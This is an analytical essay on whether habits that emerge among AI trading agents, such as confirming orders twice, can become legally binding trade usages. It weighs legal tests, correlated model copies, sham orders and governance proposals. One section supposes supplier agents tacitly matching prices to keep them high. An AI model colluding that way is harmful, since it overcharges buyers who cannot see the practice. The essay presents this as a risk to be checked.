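Suppose manufacturers and their suppliers trade through agents from three developers, A, B and C. The agents gradually come to confirm orders twice, though no developer planned it. The supplier's agent accepts the order, the buyer's agent reads the details back, and the supplier's agent accepts again. After a year, 97% of orders follow this pattern.

A pump maker's agent then orders 10,000 bearings at $3 each, and the supplier's agent accepts. Before reading the order back, the pump maker's agent finds the same bearings elsewhere for $2.80 and stops replying. The supplier ships anyway, and the pump maker refuses delivery. The contract does not say when an order becomes final, so the pump maker argues that by custom there was no order until the second confirmation.

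| Test | What the pump maker must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniform Commercial Code** | Agents confirm twice so regularly that the supplier should have expected it | The habit passes, but its legal effect is uncertain |
| **UN sales convention** | Companies in this trade also know of the practice widely, and these two knew or ought to have known | Doubtful until people at the companies notice it |
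| **Accepted as law** | Companies regard the second confirmation as something they owe each other | Probably fails |

The American test looks easy to meet when agents confirmed 97% of orders twice, but the pump maker has to prove the scope of the usage as well as its existence. The useful evidence is in the other 3% of orders, which show what happens when the second confirmation is missing. If buyers usually took and paid for those goods, the second confirmation was a precaution, and an order was final without it.

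Under the UN convention, the pump maker has to address the possibility that nobody at either company had noticed what the agents were doing. It could reply that both companies kept logs and ought to have read them. That argument is reasonable against a supplier that has traded this way for a year, but weak against one that bought its first agent last month.

A sentence in the contract stating that an order is final once the supplier accepts it would have avoided the dispute, because the usage would then not matter under either the Code or the convention. Under the Code, forty earlier orders between the same two companies, each completed with one confirmation, would also outweigh the general usage.

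### Copies of one model as evidence

The 97% may come from thousands of agents, but there are only three developers. Survey statisticians face the same difficulty when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. If *n* agents make choices with an average correlation of *r* between any two of them, they are worth this many independent observations:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

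If the correlation between agents, *r*, is 0.5, then 1,000 agents count as about 2 independent agents. Adding more copies can never raise that number above 1/*r*. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 agents count as about 10. These correlations are illustrative, and finding the real ones would require measuring how often copies agree across many different choices. Seeing that all the agents confirm twice is not enough to tell whether they agree because they are copies or because each found the practice useful.

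A supplier could use this formula to argue that the pump maker has two witnesses rather than a thousand. The pump maker's best reply is that the American test concerns expectations. A thousand earlier orders by agents built on developer A's model are excellent evidence of what the next such agent will do, because the agents are alike.

The formula matters more for an agent from a fourth developer. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success in the next case by adding one to the past successes and two to the past trials, then dividing the first by the second. If all three developers' agents confirm twice, and each developer counts as one trial, the chance that the fourth developer's agent will too is 4 in 5. With a thousand independent agents, it would be 99.9%. A court could therefore reasonably hold the customers of A, B and C to the practice while asking for more proof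 against a company whose agent runs on a new model.

Correlated behavior among AI agents also weakens one reason for giving trade usages legal force. Praštalo argues that these usages are likely to be efficient because traders have tried and tested them. But a thousand copies of an AI agent with the same inclination have tested one routine many times and may never have compared it with another.

### Manufacturing a practice

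A large buyer may prefer that orders be confirmed twice, because its agents can keep looking for a better price between the first acceptance and the second. Suppose agents place 20,000 real orders a month and confirm only 30% of them twice. The company then sets up agents that place 80,000 tiny orders with one another, all confirmed twice. At one cent an order, this costs $800 a month and raises the share of recorded orders confirmed twice from 30% to 86%. By comparison, a litigant in London's *perrera* had to find a willing merchant for every signature.

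Raw counts can mislead even when nobody is cheating. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites a study of Moltbook in which only about 12% of more than 770,000 registered agents were active during the study period.

The best remedy is to count companies instead of agents or orders. If 60 of 200 companies confirm twice, the company that placed the sham orders counts only once, and the share stays at about 30%. A court could also ignore orders between accounts with the same owner and give more weight to orders that ended in a delivery. These measures depend on knowing who is behind each agent, which NIST's tenets on agent identity are meant to make possible. A determined company could still register dozens of subsidiaries, but that is slower and more expensive than starting more copies of an agent, and it leaves records.

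Counting companies doesn't help if the sham agents also trade with everyone else. They could act as a committed minority, like those in the naming-game experiments, by refusing to complete an order without a second confirmation. The other companies' agents would then really follow the practice. None of the three tests excludes a practice because somebody promoted it. Praštalo describes ordinary usages as starting similarly, when a trader finds a solution to a problem and tries to establish it with other partners.

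Those partners, however, could judge whether the solution worked for them. When the promoter's agents leave no other way to trade, widespread adoption is much weaker evidence that anyone benefits. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, give a judge some discretion here by making widely known and regularly observed usages binding "except where the application of such a usage would be unreasonable".

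### Customs that end with an update

Suppose developer A's agents place 60% of the orders in the trade, and the company releases a new version that treats the supplier's first acceptance as final. A day later, at most 40% of orders follow the old practice. By contrast, the merchants of Lombard Street took roughly twenty years to change a clause in their insurance policies, so everybody had time to notice the change.

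A court can still recognise a practice that ended suddenly. Agents' logs record the time of each message, so a judge could apply the usage in force when the parties made the contract. Neither the American definition nor Article 9 sets a minimum age for a usage, although the legal scholar Juana Coetzee, whom Praštalo quotes, includes long existence in her definition.

Frequent updates create more difficulty for future orders. A company can reasonably expect a practice to continue only if it has some reason to think next week's agents will behave like this week's. Developers could provide such a reason by promising, say, 60 days' notice before changing how their agents confirm orders. The expectation would then rest on the developer's promise as well as on the agents' past behaviour.

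An update can also show whether a practice is a convention or only a shared habit. If A's new agents stop giving a second confirmation, find that B's and C's agents will not ship without one, and go back to giving it, the practice is a convention. If orders go through just as smoothly with one confirmation, it was probably only a habit. Without an update, researchers would have to run an experiment to learn this.

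### Habit and obligation

Regular conduct does not by itself show that anyone feels obliged. Agents may confirm an order twice because training made them cautious. They may also end every order with a thank-you message, but few people would want a court to award damages for leaving it out.

The American Code and the UNIDROIT Principles avoid the problem by not requiring a sense of obligation. The English lawyer Roy Goode, whose criticism Praštalo discusses, objected that such rules cannot distinguish usages that traders regard as binding from habit, courtesy or convenience. His objection is stronger when the traders are AI models, because they produce many polite and cautious routines.

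Goode also suggested a compromise, under which a usage would count if the trading community considers that it bears on making, proving, interpreting, performing or enforcing its members' commitments to one another. This test excludes the thank-you message without requiring anyone to believe that the law demands the usage. Double confirmation could pass, because it bears on whether a contract exists.

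Where the law requires a sense of obligation, what agents write is poor evidence of it. Agents in the OpenAI cache urged one another to honour commitments, but a developer can produce such appeals by adding a line to the instructions, and that line could create both the habit of honouring commitments and the apparent belief that doing so is a duty.

It makes more sense to look at the companies, since they would owe the duty. A buyer whose agent skips the second confirmation might offer a discount to make up for it, or suppliers might list the omission as a breach when they claim damages. In either case, people would be treating the practice as owed, at some expense to themselves. But companies that have never noticed the practice will do neither, so under the strict test agents alone probably cannot create a custom, however regular their behaviour, until people find out about it and start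 relying on it.

### Habits that harm outsiders

Suppose two suppliers' agents sell bearings at $3 and both could still make a profit at $2.60. Whenever one cuts its price to $2.80, the other matches it within a second, so neither wins new customers and both earn 20 cents less on each bearing. The agents learn to leave the price at $3 without exchanging a message about it. A pump maker that orders 10,000 bearings pays $4,000 more than it would at $2.60.

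This practice is more like a custom than double confirmation is. The agents follow it regularly, each supplier's profits depend on the other following it too, and departures bring a prompt penalty. A researcher who ranked agents' regularities by how well they were enforced might put it near the top.

Courts do not have to enforce every regular practice. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, mandatory rules such as the duty of good faith override a usage, and a judge can refuse to apply an unreasonable usage. Praštalo notes that a state can ban a usage that is unlawful or harmful to society. Competition authorities can investigate prices even if the sellers call their conduct customary.

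These safeguards depend on somebody noticing the practice and complaining. A buyer sees a price of $3 but not the price matching that keeps it there. Anyone who turns agents' habits into written rules should therefore consult the people on the other side of the market as well as the companies whose agents have the habit.

### The company pays, but the developer decides

If the pump maker loses its case, the company, not its agent, pays for the bearings. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* points out that American law already allows for contracts formed between electronic agents, even if no person reviewed what they did. The law firm FBT Gibbons expects most familiar contract doctrine to keep applying, with courts still asking whether an agent can bind its principal.

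Companies that use agents can take on a great deal of liability this way. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, Bridget McCormack, who headed the association when the protocol was launched, retells an example that she and the law professor David Hoffman gave. A manufacturer's misconfigured purchasing agent accepts a clause that requires the manufacturer to cover claims, even those arising from the supplier's own conduct. The agent completes 12,000 deals over one weekend. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices. This ratifies most of the deals, meaning that the company adopts them as its own, even though no employee has read the clause.

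A judgment against the manufacturer may not change what the agents do. The manufacturer can alter its agent's instructions or stop using the agent, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer is usually not a party to the sale. If a court declared double confirmation binding, the obligation would therefore fall on thousands of users, who would have to persuade three developers to support it.

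### A register of usages

Praštalo's own proposal is for human traders, although he would use AI to run it. He wants better evidence of usages, because a company in a dispute can seldom afford a proper survey. The commercial lawyer Djakhongir Saidov calls usages that judges accept on thin proof "phantom usages", since the judges have in effect created them. Praštalo's register would work like this:

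1. A trader describes a practice she has found useful, her line of business, where she and her partner are based, and how long they have followed it.
2. The system sends the description to the partner, who confirms or corrects it.
3. Other traders search the register for solutions, try the practice, and add their own confirmations.
4. The system counts how widely traders follow it and suggests when it may have become a usage. A person then accepts or rejects that finding.

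The register could also show where a usage stops applying. Bernstein's examples of disagreement within a trade include the "2×4", a lumber size that meant different things in the American West and the South. Praštalo replies that each group had a clear usage, and that the courts' task is to find the boundaries of each usage.

He rejects collecting contracts instead, because traders keep them confidential and a rule they write into every contract may be one they do not take for granted. But his solution is also biased, because he would ask traders to submit the practices they want others to adopt. Five hundred entries in favour of double confirmation would show that it has supporters, but not how many traders confirm once and never thought of registering that practice. Partners would also vouch for each other, as merchants did in the *perrera*.

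Agents' logs could correct part of this bias, since they record the exceptions as well as the rule and nobody has to remember to submit them. But they would also make sham entries much easier to produce, so a register for agents would need to verify companies' identities from the start. Praštalo is mostly concerned with persuading enough traders to take part, and suggests offering them free premium features for a limited period.

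### Making written terms easy to find

In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that has administered disputes since 1926, launched the Legal Context Protocol with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that works with the legal industry. The protocol gives agents a standard way to find a seller's written terms and prove later what those terms were.

1. The seller puts a small file at a fixed address on its website. According to the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the file has one required field, a link to the terms.
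2. The buyer's agent downloads the terms and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the document. It compares this with the fingerprint quoted for the transaction.
3. If the agent goes ahead, the fingerprint is recorded with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either side can compute the fingerprint again from its own copy and show that nothing has changed.

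The bearing supplier could have used the protocol to publish a term making its first acceptance final, which would have overridden any custom to the contrary. If many sellers did this, custom would matter less. Suppliers could also publish a clause requiring two confirmations, which would then spread from seller to seller as a contract term. Kadens thinks many rules of medieval merchants spread this way.

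The association says the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable. The protocol also does nothing about agents that make mistakes or exceed their authority. For the 12,000 weekend deals, the fingerprints would prove exactly which terms the agent had accepted, which might help the suppliers more than the manufacturer. In an early description of the protocol, the Legal Context Protocol project treated an agent as having implicitly consented if it found the terms and proceeded, but a court could decide otherwise.

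Sellers can choose to name a law and a way of resolving disputes. An earlier draft of the specification used the association's own arbitration rules as the example for this optional field. The Bruges consuls also wrote rules that brought cases to their own court, but they fined merchants who went elsewhere. Sellers using the protocol can name any tribunal or none. The association plans to hand the protocol to a neutral foundation, and McCormack has mentioned the Linux Foundation.

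The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises McCormack and Hoffman's wider argument that companies should build the legal infrastructure deliberately rather than leave courts to define it case by case. That would give companies more predictable rules, and it would give those that take part early more influence over the rules than a later litigant would have.

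### Institutions designed in advance

Ruan makes the most extensive proposal, a set of institutions for agents that meet across the internet. He starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's claim that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and pass on its values. Ruan divides each function into four, which gives sixteen institutions, including a legislature, a court and a body that enforces the rules with graduated penalties. Human values are meant to constrain the rules, which in turn are meant to constrain what agents may do for profit.

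Under a design like this, double confirmation could go through a procedure that people can inspect. Somebody would report the practice, a rule-making body would hear objections and decide whether to adopt it, and a court would handle disputed cases. People could then see when a habit was about to become a rule and stop that from happening, which would be particularly useful with a habit like matching prices.

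Ruan compared the design with what exists around OpenClaw, software that people use to run their own agents. He found at most 19% of the 64 functions on his list in place, and no coordination between the institutions. The 19% figure assumes that Parsons's list of what a society needs is right, and it counts each function as either present or absent. Under different assumptions, the result ranged from 17% to 30%.

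Ruan concedes that some agents will try to get around the institutions, so he relies on economic penalties and cryptographic controls rather than agents' goodwill. He also argues for building them early, before habits become fixed. The risk, as in Zdybel's account of designed rules, is that designers must choose rules before practice has shown which ones are useful.

| | Praštalo's register | Legal Context Protocol | Ruan's institutions |
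|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom would it bind?** | Companies that trade, if the applicable law recognises the usage | Companies whose agents accept the terms | Agents directly, under rules that people constrain |
| **Who finds the custom?** | Software counts, a person checks, and a court decides | Nobody; the seller writes the terms | Bodies that make and interpret rules |
| **What sanction follows?** | A lost lawsuit or arbitration | Whatever the terms and the tribunal provide | Graduated penalties, including economic ones |
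| **How does the rule change?** | Traders change their practice and the counts follow | Each seller publishes new terms for later orders | The rule-making body amends it |
| **Has anyone tried it?** | No | The specification has been public since June 2026 | No, it is a design |

None of the three binds developers directly. Payment companies may have more influence over them. In an article on commerce law and AI agents, FBT Gibbons argues that card networks and payment processors could shape this market before courts or regulators do, if they decide that some purchases by agents are too risky or too hard to dispute fairly. A network could, for example, refuse refunds on any order the agents had not confirmed twice. Developers would probably add the second confirmation quickly, because customers would avoid an agent whose purchases they could not dispute. The rule would then apply to suppliers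 who had never followed the practice, and the network would not have to prove that the practice was a custom.
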